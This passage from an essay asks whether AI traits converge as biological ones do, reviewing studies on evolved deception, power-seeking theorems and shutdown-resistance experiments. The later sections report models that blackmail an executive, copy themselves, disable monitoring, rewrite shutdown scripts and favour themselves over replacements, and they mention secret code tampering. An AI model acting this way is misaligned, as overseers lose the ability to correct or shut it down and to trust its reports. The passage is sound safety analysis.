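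The trait must also be reachable by gradual steps. Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues divide the evolution of a new ability into three phases. Earlier mutations make the ability possible, another mutation produces a weak version of it, and later ones improve it. In the citrate population, an earlier mutation that improved the use of acetate, a waste product, also happened to prepare the cells for citrate. Training faces a similar restriction. If a complicated strategy raises the score only when every part is in place, and having half the parts lowers it, small adjustments to the weights are unlikely to build the strategy from nothing. But pretraining on human text may already have supplied the parts, much as the earlier mutations did for the bacteria.

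If a problem requires a trait, the trait should still appear when the optimizer or architecture changes. Parasites evolved among the self-copying programs of Tierra, which have no cells or DNA, so parasitism doesn't depend on the chemistry of life. If a trait appears only in one type of network, or only with one training method, that network or method is probably part of the cause.

If the supposed pressure caused the trait, the trait should be missing where the pressure is missing. In field experiments that Blount and colleagues describe, guppies evolved slower life histories in places without predators, as expected if predators had favored faster ones.

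Finally, the answer depends on how precisely the forecaster describes the trait, because a general trait, such as having an eye, recurs more readily than a specific one, such as having a human eye. Octopuses and humans independently evolved eyes with lenses, but only the human eye has a blind spot, because its nerve fibers run in front of the light-sensitive cells and pass through a gap in them. In the citrate replays, the ability to use citrate likewise came back much more reliably than the mutation behind it. Of the 19 new citrate users, eight had a duplicated stretch of DNA like the original's, six had a piece of DNA inserted in a nearby gene, and five had various other mutations. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, also argues that some predictability can emerge at higher levels even though individual mutations are unpredictable.

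A forecast about AI should be as specific as the task's demands allow and no more so. A trait described vaguely enough is bound to recur. Birds, bats and insects all fly, for example, but an engineer couldn't work out from a forecast of "flight" what kind of wing to expect. But if a task requires only that an agent avoid interruptions, the forecast shouldn't include fear.

Even a trait that passes every test is convergent only from certain starting points. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes from ancestors that already had backbones, while jellyfish live in the same water and look nothing like them.

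### What observers get to see

Human history is a biased sample for estimating which traits are likely. Suppose intelligent life arises on one habitable planet in a billion. If the universe has enough planets, some will still produce beings who ask how likely intelligence is, and all of them will find that it evolved in their own history. They would find the same thing if it arose on every habitable planet, so its evolution on Earth does little to show which is true.

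The bias affects any trait that observers need, which probably includes the ability to learn and may include curiosity and cooperation. It is much weaker for traits that evolved outside the human lineage. Many plants in dry places have independently evolved forms of photosynthesis that lose less water, and people would exist to observe this whether it had happened twice or fifty times. For the same reason, octopus intelligence is better evidence than human intelligence that intelligence is convergent.

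Readers of AI research also see a selected sample of results. Suppose a striking pattern appears in only 5% of the ways to set up a network. If twenty research groups each try one at random, there is a 64% chance that at least one finds the pattern, and that group is the most likely to publish.

### Grid cells in artificial networks

Neuroscientists have long debated whether brains and artificial networks converge. Grid cells are brain cells that help animals navigate. Each one fires at many places in a room, and those places form a regular hexagonal grid. If a network trained only to navigate developed the same pattern, this would suggest that navigation requires it.

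In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks to track their position by adding up their own movements (path integration), and some units became active in grid-like patterns. But *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the field, notes that these grids were often square instead of hexagonal. Another team found somewhat grid-like units in a large reinforcement learning model, but critics suspected that smoothed random noise would look just as grid-like. A third team got hexagonal grids sorted into groups, as in the brain, but had built the groups into the network.

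*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer et al., 2022) argues that the appearance of grid cells in neural networks trained to navigate depended on the researchers' choices, so it was poor evidence that navigation itself requires grid cells.

*Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that minor training choices can affect whether a network develops hexagonal grids. The paper tested a high and a low learning rate (the step size in training), each with a strict and a loose limit on the size of the gradient. Only the low rate with the strict limit produced hexagonal grids. At the higher rate, some four-sided grids appeared, and they became widespread when the limit was also loose. These grids also appeared in a network that had no memory and navigated by sight alone. Such a network can't track its position by adding up its past movements, which is called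 path integration, so path integration isn't necessary for a grid-like pattern.

The 2026 review still concludes that networks trained to path-integrate naturally develop grid cells. But the way some of these networks were trained made grid cells more likely. In one model, researchers trained the network to predict the activity of place cells, brain cells that typically fire in one part of a room, using a particular mathematical shape for that activity. Because the training target included part of the brain's navigation system, the network's grid cells weren't fully independent of the brain's.

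Networks that have to represent space often develop some kind of repeating pattern, and this has held across several architectures and tasks. The evidence that the pattern will be hexagonal is weaker, because that depends much more on the details of training. If a step size can change the shape of a grid, forecasters should be careful about predicting anything as specific as a human emotion from the demands of a task.

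### What a theorem can prove

However often a trait appears in experiments, only a proof can show that it must appear. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model. Here, containing a world model means that the agent's choices hold enough information to work out, within a known error, how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent came to exist, so it covers both evolved animals and trained networks that meet its assumptions.

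The proof works by giving the agent choices that reveal what it must know. Suppose a robot's world contains a sticky door that opens on a fifth of pushes. Someone gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- press a blue button, then push the door 20 times and have it open at most *k* times;
- press a red button, then push the door 20 times and have it open more than *k* times.

A perfectly competent robot presses red if *k* is 3, because the door has a 59% chance of opening more than three times, and blue if *k* is 4, because there is a 63% chance of four openings or fewer. The switch shows that the door opens on about 4 pushes in 20. Asking similar questions about every action in every situation would reveal the rules of the robot's whole world.

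Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues put a limit on the error:

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

- P is the true probability that the action leads to the result.
- n is the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle.
- δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent, where 0 means that it does equally well and 0.5 means that it succeeds at least half as often.

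For the sticky door, P is 0.2. If δ is 0.5, an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps must contain an estimate of P within 8 percentage points of the true value. For goals of 401 steps, the estimate must be within 4 points. So even an unreliable agent needs an accurate world model if it can pursue long enough goals.

The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the world has a finite number of situations and fixed rules, and that the agent sees everything relevant and never chooses at random. It also assumes that it is possible to get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover a world in which people can permanently delete the agent.

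Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that choose at random and can't see everything, as long as δ is below 0.5. He admits it is odd that the goals concern the real state of the world, since an agent could then achieve one without knowing it. He also says the result might no longer hold if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

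Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. They recovered fairly accurate world models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. However, they proved that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action can perform perfectly without a world model.

A theorem can also prove less than its name suggests. People often cite the "good regulator theorem" of 1970 as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that a controller that does the same thing in every situation can count as a "model" under that theorem. Their own, much stricter definition requires a model to predict what will happen.

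Even so, we can infer almost nothing about motives from the result. The agent in the theorem is given its goal, and it would try to keep the door shut as readily as to open it. Richens and colleagues also say they proved that a world model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem does support one premise of means-end reasoning, since an agent that contains a world model has the information to work out what its actions would lead to. But that information can be poor for rare events. With the same 101 steps and a δ of 0.5, an agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand server crash as impossible and still be within the limit.

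### Using the tests

No theorem of this kind exists for loyalty, kindness or fear, so forecasts about them have to rely on the tests. A failed test doesn't always rule a behavior out. For example, an agent that can plan may work out a strategy that training could never have built in small steps.

| Test | Result that suggests convergence | Result that suggests an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Independent origins | The trait appears in systems with no common ancestor, training text or design | Every known case goes back to one source |
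| Functional demand | A description of the task, with no mention of humans, explains why the trait is needed | The explanation works only for a creature with human needs |
| Alternatives | Few other solutions work as well | Other solutions are as good or easier to reach |
| Gradual route | Small steps toward the trait each help, or earlier training has supplied the parts | The trait helps only when complete, and the parts are missing |
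| Change of optimizer or architecture | The trait still appears | The trait appears only with particular methods or settings |
| Absence of the pressure | Systems that never faced the pressure lack the trait | The trait is just as common without the pressure |
| Level of description | The trait recurs in as much detail as the forecast gives | Only a vaguer version recurs |

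## Deception

Deception is a good first trait for these tests because researchers have watched it evolve in simulated robots that were never trained on human text. People also readily project it onto machines, so a forecast needs a definition that doesn't assume a human mind.

### What counts as deception

Some moths have wing markings that mislead predators, though the moths don't know they are disguised. Biologists call this functional deception. A sender deceives a receiver in this sense if its signal gives the receiver a false belief, the receiver acts on that belief, and the sender gains as a result. For a very simple receiver, a "belief" means only that it responds as if something were true.

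*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI systems. Its formal definition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's, which is hard to apply when the sender is a moth. Comparing the receiver's belief with the facts works for moths, robots and language models.

Lying also requires an intent to mislead. Some researchers look for this intent in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Chen and colleagues caution that this reasoning may not reveal the model's real intentions.

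A false statement can also be a mistake. Suppose a coding agent reports that every test passed when two failed. Chen and colleagues suggest three signs that such a report is more than a mistake: it is more common when the benefit is larger, it recurs in similar situations, and it brings the benefit by changing what the reader does. If the agent misreports failures just as often when nobody will read the report, it is probably making mistakes.

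Role-play is deceptive only if the receiver doesn't know about it. A model that plays a swindler in a story deceives nobody, because the user asked for the story. Emailing a false invoice to a stranger who pays it is functional deception, even if the model is playing the same character.

### Boudry's objection

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that even the moth's kind of deception requires an "interest" in the result, which language models lack. The genes behind a moth's disguise have such an interest because they become more common when the disguise works, but a deployed model's future spread, he writes, doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He concludes that models only appear to deceive, much as a chatbot can appear to love.

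But training can supply the feedback that Boudry says is missing. If misleading reports earn more reward than honest ones, training strengthens whatever in the network produces the misleading ones. Even if this feedback stops at release and the weights no longer change, the model can go on misleading users because misleading the raters earned reward during training. Similarly, a moth's markings still fool birds after it has laid its last egg and has nothing more to gain from them. The moth has those markings because they fooled birds in the past.

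Boudry also quotes the researcher Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" rather than on whole systems trying to survive. This doesn't help the objection much, because Boudry's own account of the moth attributes the interest to its genes, which are also only parts of a system.

A model may produce a deceptive-looking message because it is imitating deceptive people in its training text, rather than because selection favored deception.

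### Bluffing with three cards

Kuhn poker, a game that the mathematician Harold Kuhn designed for analysis, shows that misleading an opponent can help a player win without any human psychology. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take a card from a deck of one king, one queen and one jack. The third card stays hidden. The first player can check (pass) or bet one chip. After a check, the second player can also check or bet one chip. If both players check, the higher card wins the pot. If the second player bets, the first player must either fold and lose the pot or call by matching the bet.

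Suppose the first player holds the queen and checks. The second player is equally likely to hold the king or the jack. Betting with the king is safe because the king can't lose. The jack would lose if the players compared cards, so a second player who holds it can win only by betting and getting the first player to fold.

Let the second player always bet with the king, and bet with the jack with probability b. If the queen-holder calls, she wins 3 chips against the jack (the pot of 2 plus the bet) and loses 1 against the king. Calling and folding are equally good for her when

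3b = 1, so b = 1/3

The table gives the second player's average result per hand at different rates of bluffing, if the first player always checks at first and responds to bets as well as possible.

| How often the second player bluffs with the jack | Best response with the queen | Second player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Fold | 0 |
| One time in three | Fold or call | Gains 1/18 of a chip |
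| Always | Call | Loses 1/6 of a chip |

A program with no concept of an opponent could follow the best strategy by using a random number generator. Players have a reason to bluff because the rules give them opposed interests and hide their cards. Bluffing also depends on honesty, since a player holding the queen has reason to fold only because three out of four bets are made with the king, and a player who always bluffs does worse than one who never bluffs.

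### Robots that hid their food

The poker calculation shows that deception can be advantageous, but not that selection would produce it. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) tested this with simulated robots. Groups of ten looked for food in an arena that also contained poison. The food and the poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Robots gained points for time spent near the food and lost points for time near the poison. They could also flash a blue light that the others could see. Flashing carried no penalty itself, but attracting other robots to the food could lose a robot its place, because only eight could fit around it.

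Each robot had a small neural network whose settings came from 33 artificial genes, which started out random. In every generation, the researchers took the 20% of robots with the best individual scores, recombined and mutated their genes, and randomly sorted the offspring into new groups. They ran this for 500 generations and repeated the experiment 20 times.

In a control experiment, the researchers made every robot flash at random. As the robots got better at finding food and staying there, blue light became concentrated around the food. This unintentionally revealed the food's location, and other robots evolved to steer toward the light.

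When the robots' genes controlled the flashing, the light at first revealed the food's location in the same way. But from about generation 16 it became much less informative, because robots evolved to flash less, especially near food. By the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near food, while 11.2% flashed more than half the time they were there. Mitri and colleagues explain that as the light became less informative, robots paid less attention to it, so flashing near food attracted fewer competitors and selection against flashing there weakened.

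These robots mostly withheld information, which is a borderline case of deception. An earlier experiment produced a clearer one. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, varied whether group members were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether they selected the best individuals or the best groups:

| Group members | Selection of | Signals that evolved |
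|---|---|---|
| Identical | Best groups | Honest |
| Identical | Best individuals | Honest |
| Unrelated | Best groups | Honest |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Misleading |

The honest robots either flashed near the food and approached blue light, or flashed near the poison and avoided blue light. When the robots were unrelated and selected individually, they tended to flash far from the food. In 17 of 20 repeats, the others were still attracted to the light. These groups collected less food than control groups whose lights didn't work, so being able to communicate made them worse off.

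This experiment is the best evidence that selection can produce deception without human text. The robots, task and mutation method stayed the same, and deception appeared only when a robot could gain at its neighbors' expense. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, again found reliable signals among highly related robots and unreliable ones among unrelated robots. They also found that the frequency of signaling was a poor predictor of its reliability.

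Chen and colleagues describe deception as an inherent accompaniment to advanced intelligence. But the robots in the 2007 experiment had networks with only 30 connections, and the same network could evolve to be honest or misleading. *After 150 years of watching*, a review of research on animal behavior, concludes from this experiment that deception alone is a poor basis for comparing minds. It recommends comparing how complex the deception is and how well it carries over to new contexts.

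### Language models that compete for customers

Evidence from language models is harder to interpret, because their training text includes a great deal about lying. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only the bidders' statements. A second copy of GPT-4o compares those statements with the facts but never penalizes a bidder.

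After a practice session, each agent reflected on the result and rewrote its instructions. When the instructions didn't mention deception, the agents' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of their turns that contained a false claim also rose, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5.

The experiment by Ying and colleagues is too limited to support their conclusion that deception emerges spontaneously as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. Before the agents revised their instructions, they had already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, so most of the deception was there from the start. They revised their instructions only once, their weights never changed, and the experiment didn't test whether honest agents could invade a population of liars.

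The comparison with honesty is also unclear, because some agents advised to win without lying still made false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 made over five distinct false claims per session after this advice, compared with about 3.7 for agents that didn't get it. Gemini also won every contract in a smaller set of scenarios. Strategies from agents told to deceive carried over better to nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every time with these strategies, while Qwen's supposedly honest strategy won 67%. This suggests that false promises are easy to reuse, at least with a client who can't check them.

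El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did change the weights. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the winning message. The other also trained it to predict what the audience thought. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false claims:

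| False claims in | Model | Before training | After imitating winners | After also predicting the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Election messages | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Election messages | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

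False claims usually became more common after training, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. But most messages still contained no detected falsehoods, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often.

The results don't show that the false claims won votes or sales. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate after it imitated winners, but its win rate barely changed. Some errors, such as reporting 80 deaths in a bombing instead of at least 78, wouldn't obviously attract readers. A better test would take pairs of messages that differ only in one false claim and measure how often the audience prefers the false version. Training another model on randomly chosen messages would show how much inaccuracy comes from the extra training itself.

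### AIs that design their successors

Selection for deception could also act over many generations of AI systems. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AIs that write their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. An AI's fitness is its rate of reproduction, and Harris considers what happens if it has two parts:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deceiving evaluators

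He proves that the population will approach the highest reachable value of both. Suppose the most capable AI multiplies tenfold per generation if it is honest, and successful deception adds three to that factor, so an equally capable deceiver multiplies thirteenfold. If the two start equally common and copy themselves exactly, deceivers will outnumber honest AIs by about 190 to 1 after 20 generations.

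The proof assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which can only make more copies of itself. Without such conditions, even average fitness need not rise. The proof also assumes that capability and deception vary independently, so an AI never has to trade one for the other. Harris leaves out communication between AIs and how people respond to what AIs do.

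The model assumes that deception adds to fitness, so a forecaster can't use it to find out whether this is true. If evaluators caught deceivers and gave them less computing power, deception would reduce fitness, and the same mathematics would predict selection for honesty.

### When honesty wins

Selection favors deception only when the sender gains from an action that the receiver wouldn't take if it knew the truth. Unrelated robots competing for food had this conflict of interest, but groups of identical robots didn't, because a robot that helped its neighbors helped copies of its own genes. Coding agents that share a reward for finishing a project would similarly have little reason to mislead each other about bugs, though they might all gain by misleading whoever grades the project.

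The receiver must also respond to the signal and be unable to check it easily. Blue light could not have misled robots that ignored it. The clients in Ying and colleagues' experiment were easy to mislead because they had to rely on the bidders' claims about price and deadline. Harris suggests allocating computing power to AIs based on their results on well-defined tasks instead of on human judgment. This would remove the reward for fooling human evaluators, but he accepts that AIs could still exploit flaws in the tasks.

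Finally, the penalty for being caught must not be too large. In Kuhn poker, suppose a player whose bluff fails has to pay a fine. If the first player checks every hand and the second player bluffs with the jack, the first player holds the king half the time and always calls with it. Even if the first player always folds the queen, bluffing gains 2 chips half the time and loses 1 chip plus the fine the other half, compared with checking. Any fine above 1 chip makes bluffing the worse choice.

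The chance of being caught matters as much as the penalty in deterring deception. If a false promise earns a bidder an extra $2,000 on average and the client discovers it 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $20,000 for honesty to pay better. If the client discovers it 80% of the time, a penalty above $2,500 is enough. Repeated dealings can also deter false promises, because a bidder who gets caught may lose later contracts. Floreano and colleagues mention reputation and returned favors as possible reasons why humans communicate cooperatively even with non-relatives.

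### Is deception convergent?

Deceptive acts pass most of the tests for a convergent trait, but only where these conditions hold. They arose independently in moths and robots, and they work for reasons unrelated to human needs. The robots could also evolve concealment gradually, because each small reduction in flashing near food kept some competitors away. When Floreano and colleagues removed the conflict of interest, the deception disappeared.

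The language-model experiments are weaker evidence for convergence. Ying and colleagues' agents already made false claims before they revised their instructions, and all six had learned from human text, so they aren't six independent origins of deception. The experiments do show that language models already produce deception that training could strengthen.

A forecast should also stay general, because competition may make some misleading signal likely without determining which one. The robots turned off their lights near food or flashed them in the wrong place, while the bidding agents promised deadlines they couldn't meet. An agent may also never need to deceive if it can win honestly, for example by doing the job better.

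There is much weaker evidence for a standing motive to deceive, one that leads an agent to mislead others whether or not it gains anything. In Kuhn poker, a player with such a motive would bluff too often and lose. The robots probably had no motive to deceive. A robot with a motive to hide food might lead its rivals away from the food if its blue light were jammed on, but nothing suggests that a network with a few dozen settings could work that out.

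Some language models seem to deceive deliberately. When the rules allowed deception, Gemini chose to deceive in 80% of turns, according to its written reflections. But its task was to win contracts, so the deception could have been instrumental. A schemer's deception would also be instrumental. It would mislead its developers to achieve some later aim, and would have no reason to continue once honesty served that aim better.

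Ying and colleagues wrote bidder profiles with trade-offs that gave the bidders a reason to misrepresent themselves. To test for a standing motive to deceive, researchers could add bidders who meet every requirement and would win by telling the truth. If those agents still made false claims, researchers could then make each false claim lower their chance of winning. An agent that understood this and kept deceiving would have either a motive to deceive or a habit that no longer served its goal.

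## Self-preservation and resource acquisition

An agent gains by deceiving people only when they want something different from what it wants, but almost any unfinished job is a reason to keep running. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, built a general argument on this, which he presented at a conference in March 2008. It has roughly five steps:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions that are most likely to achieve its goal.
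2. A powerful enough system can rewrite its own software. A better design helps with everything it does later, so it will improve itself.
3. To keep those changes in the service of its present goal, it will write the goal down as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It will also get rid of irrational habits that waste resources.
4. A system that is switched off does nothing more for its goal, so it will try to stay on.
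5. More space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so it will acquire them, and it has no built-in reason to care whom this hurts.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation, Omohundro gives the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. He expects it to resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess."

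He calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The robot's goal of staying on is likewise instrumental.

Step 3 is the weakest. Omohundro supports it with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so could drive in circles forever. A theorem in economics shows that any agent that doesn't act as if it were maximizing a utility function is vulnerable to some loss of this kind. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that this doesn't mean an AI will be driven to become a perfect maximizer, and Bostrom notes that inconsistency does little harm to an agent that never meets anyone trying to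 exploit it. But step 4 doesn't depend on step 3, because a robot with inconsistent preferences about cities still can't play chess when it is off.

Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, has fewer premises. Some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. Intelligent agents tend to recognize what is useful to them, so many will probably pursue these things. Survival is one of them if the agent's goal extends into the future and the agent could act on it later. Resources are another, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything an agent might want.

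Neither argument depends on natural selection. Omohundro mentions evolution only as a pressure that removes irrational behavior when competitors exploit it, and Bostrom mentions evolution only to contrast aliens with AIs. Boudry and Friederich, who write about natural selection, also treat instrumental convergence as a separate argument.

### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove that the optimal policy tends to seek power for a wide range of goals. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to one end state, and the right door leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three others. The agent will stay in its end state forever, so it wants the one with the highest reward. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely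 to be the best, so the best one is behind the right door with probability 3/4.

The theorem doesn't need independent draws. Four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest reward behind the right door. Whatever rewards we start with, most rearrangements favor the door with more options, which is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favor it.

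Shutdown is like the left door, because an agent that is off stays in one state. In the video game *Pac-Man*, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of states. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore make staying alive the better choice, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The proof covers agents that act perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. The result about shutdown also assumes that they maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no preference for the right door, since each door opens onto just one state. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents will also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

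The assumption about goals matters most for forecasting. The theorem gives every rearrangement of the rewards the same weight, but training doesn't. If developers regularly reward an agent for accepting shutdown, they deliberately put the 10 behind the left door. Also, if the three end states on the right are identical offices that always have the same reward, the right door is best only half the time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

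*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a later extension by Krakovna and Kramar, who considered only goals that an agent could have learned from its training. They argued that such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. If training never involves shutdown, it doesn't determine how the agent will value being shut down, so the counting argument can apply to that value. But *The Veto Variable* notes that Turner himself has since argued that trained networks don't optimize reward, which is a reason for caution about all of these results.

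### Thorstad's and Gallow's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorem gives little support to the prediction that AIs will disempower humanity, because it shows at most that an agent with dangerous aims would resist being switched off, not that agents will have such aims. That seems right, but resistance to shutdown is still a serious problem, because developers rely on being able to switch off a system that has gone wrong in any way.

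He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has twelve states and the outside world has three. With independent rewards, the best state is in Dreamland 80% of the time, so most agents should go there willingly. If they would, designers have an easy way to retire an AI. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would find all twelve states equally pointless, then counting states is a poor way to predict whether agents will resist shutdown.

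The best reply doesn't rely on counting states. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that an agent that stays on can still choose to do nothing, which has roughly the same result as being off. Staying on therefore includes everything shutdown offers and adds other options. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set of options. He admits that treating doing nothing as equivalent to being off is somewhat idealized. The two differ if, for example, the operators need the server for a project that the agent also values.

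Thorstad's last objection is that other goals an agent might have had reveal little about what it will do with the goals it has. He would help an old lady across the street and wouldn't rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each additional crime he could commit increases the number of ways to rearrange his values so that they favor a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Krakovna and Kramar's result suggests a reply. Thorstad's upbringing settled how he feels about robbery, but an agent's training may never have settled how it values shutdown. If so, whether the objection applies to a model will depend on what its training covered.

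Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random and uses decision theory to work out how it would choose. He finds biases toward choices that leave less to chance, that preserve the agent's desires, and that allow more choices later. He finds no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He also warns against defining power as the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, because that makes power useful by definition.

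Tarsney answers by defining power without reference to what an agent wants. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If a new position widens that range in every direction, any agent that cares about outcomes at all will prefer it, and will run some risk to get it. For example, an agent that values its present position at 0.5, a more powerful one at 0.6 and failure at 0 should try for the powerful position whenever the chance of failure is below one in six. Money, energy and computing power might widen an agent's range in this way, but Tarsney calls the link to resources more tenuous than the link to survival, because real resources don't help with every conceivable aim.

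He also proves that no ranking by power can cover every choice. For example, with four possible outcomes, one kind of power might let an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any single outcome to 50%, leaving the rest equally likely. An agent that likes three of the outcomes should rule out the fourth, which guarantees it an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one should raise that outcome's chance to 50%, because ruling out another would raise it to only 33%. We can't say which power an agent will want without knowing something about its goals.

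Tarsney concludes that convergence is most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It may be of little use for predicting agents surrounded by rivals, because seeking power is risky for them and closes off other options. Gallow told critics of an earlier draft of his paper that they should object to how he spreads probability over possible desires, and asked what they would use instead. For language models, the obvious answer is to look at how trained models behave.

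### Three causes of the same conduct

A model that resists shutdown could be doing so for at least three reasons:

- It has a survival drive, because systems that kept themselves running left more copies than systems that didn't. The drive should then appear whatever the model is working on.
- It has a task to finish. Its resistance should then depend on how much work is left and on what its instructions put first.
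- It is imitating a character who fears death. Its resistance should then depend on how the situation is described, such as how final the shutdown sounds.

A survival drive is the least likely explanation for self-preservation in current models, since people decide which models to copy. It would be more likely in AIs that spread by copying themselves. The experiments are therefore most useful for judging whether the behavior comes from the model's task or its character, though some of them suggest it is a by-product of training instead.

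### Blackmail and sabotage

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reviews the best-known experiments. In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several companies. Each model handled an ordinary business task as an email agent for a fictional firm. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

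The researchers had removed the less harmful ways for the model to achieve its goal, so the results can't show how often models would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Instructing models not to blackmail people or leak information made such behavior less common but didn't eliminate it. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning, which counts against the idea that it was knowingly playing along with a test. It could still have been imitating a character. A secret affair and a deadline that afternoon are familiar parts of a thriller, and training on stories about admirable AIs did reduce blackmail. By 2026, newer Claude models blackmailed the executive rarely or never, although Anthropic had found other misconduct in agents working on their own, such as secretly tampering with code.

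Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024 by giving it a goal to pursue at all costs and letting it find messages about its replacement or about a system monitoring it. The model tried to copy itself in about 2% of the replacement tests and to disable the monitoring in about 5% of the others. When the researchers removed the strong instructions about the goal, attempts to disable monitoring fell below 1%. We would expect this if most of the behavior came from the assigned goal.

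Palisade Research, where Schlatter and colleagues ran their experiments on incomplete tasks, used a simpler design. A model solved a series of math problems and read a warning that asking for the next one would trigger a script to shut it down. With no instruction about whether to comply, OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow itself to be shut down, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always let the script run.

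Rajamanoharan and Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, offered a less alarming explanation in 2025. As Migliarini and colleagues summarize it, the resistance might result from conflicting instructions. A model told both to solve every problem and to accept a shutdown may guess wrong about which matters more. The fall from 79 runs to 7 fits this explanation well, though o3's remaining 7 are harder to account for.

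In October 2025, Palisade tested whether ambiguous instructions explained the resistance by telling models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Resistance fell in most models but usually didn't disappear, and Grok 4 still interfered with shutdown in about 90% of runs. Ambiguity therefore can't fully explain Grok 4's behavior, unless it misunderstood the clearer instruction. Models also resisted more when told they would never run again. A character who fears death would care about never running again, but an agent that only wanted to finish the problems would care only if it expected to resume them later.

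Palisade's researchers suggest another possible cause. Reinforcement learning on math and coding mostly rewards correct answers, so it may teach models to work around obstacles, including a shutdown script. In that case, selection would have produced shutdown resistance as a by-product of persistence at tasks. Researchers could test this by replacing the shutdown script with a harmless obstacle, such as a script that changes the screen's color and blocks the next problem. If a model removed both scripts equally often, it would be showing persistence rather than self-preservation.

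### Models that judge their own replacements

In the 2026 benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues, models often favored whichever system they were told they were, even though the scenarios included no unfinished task. In each of the 1,000 scenarios, the replacement outperformed the system in use by up to five percentage points on average. A version of Grok 4 showed the bias most often, in 77.7% of scenarios.

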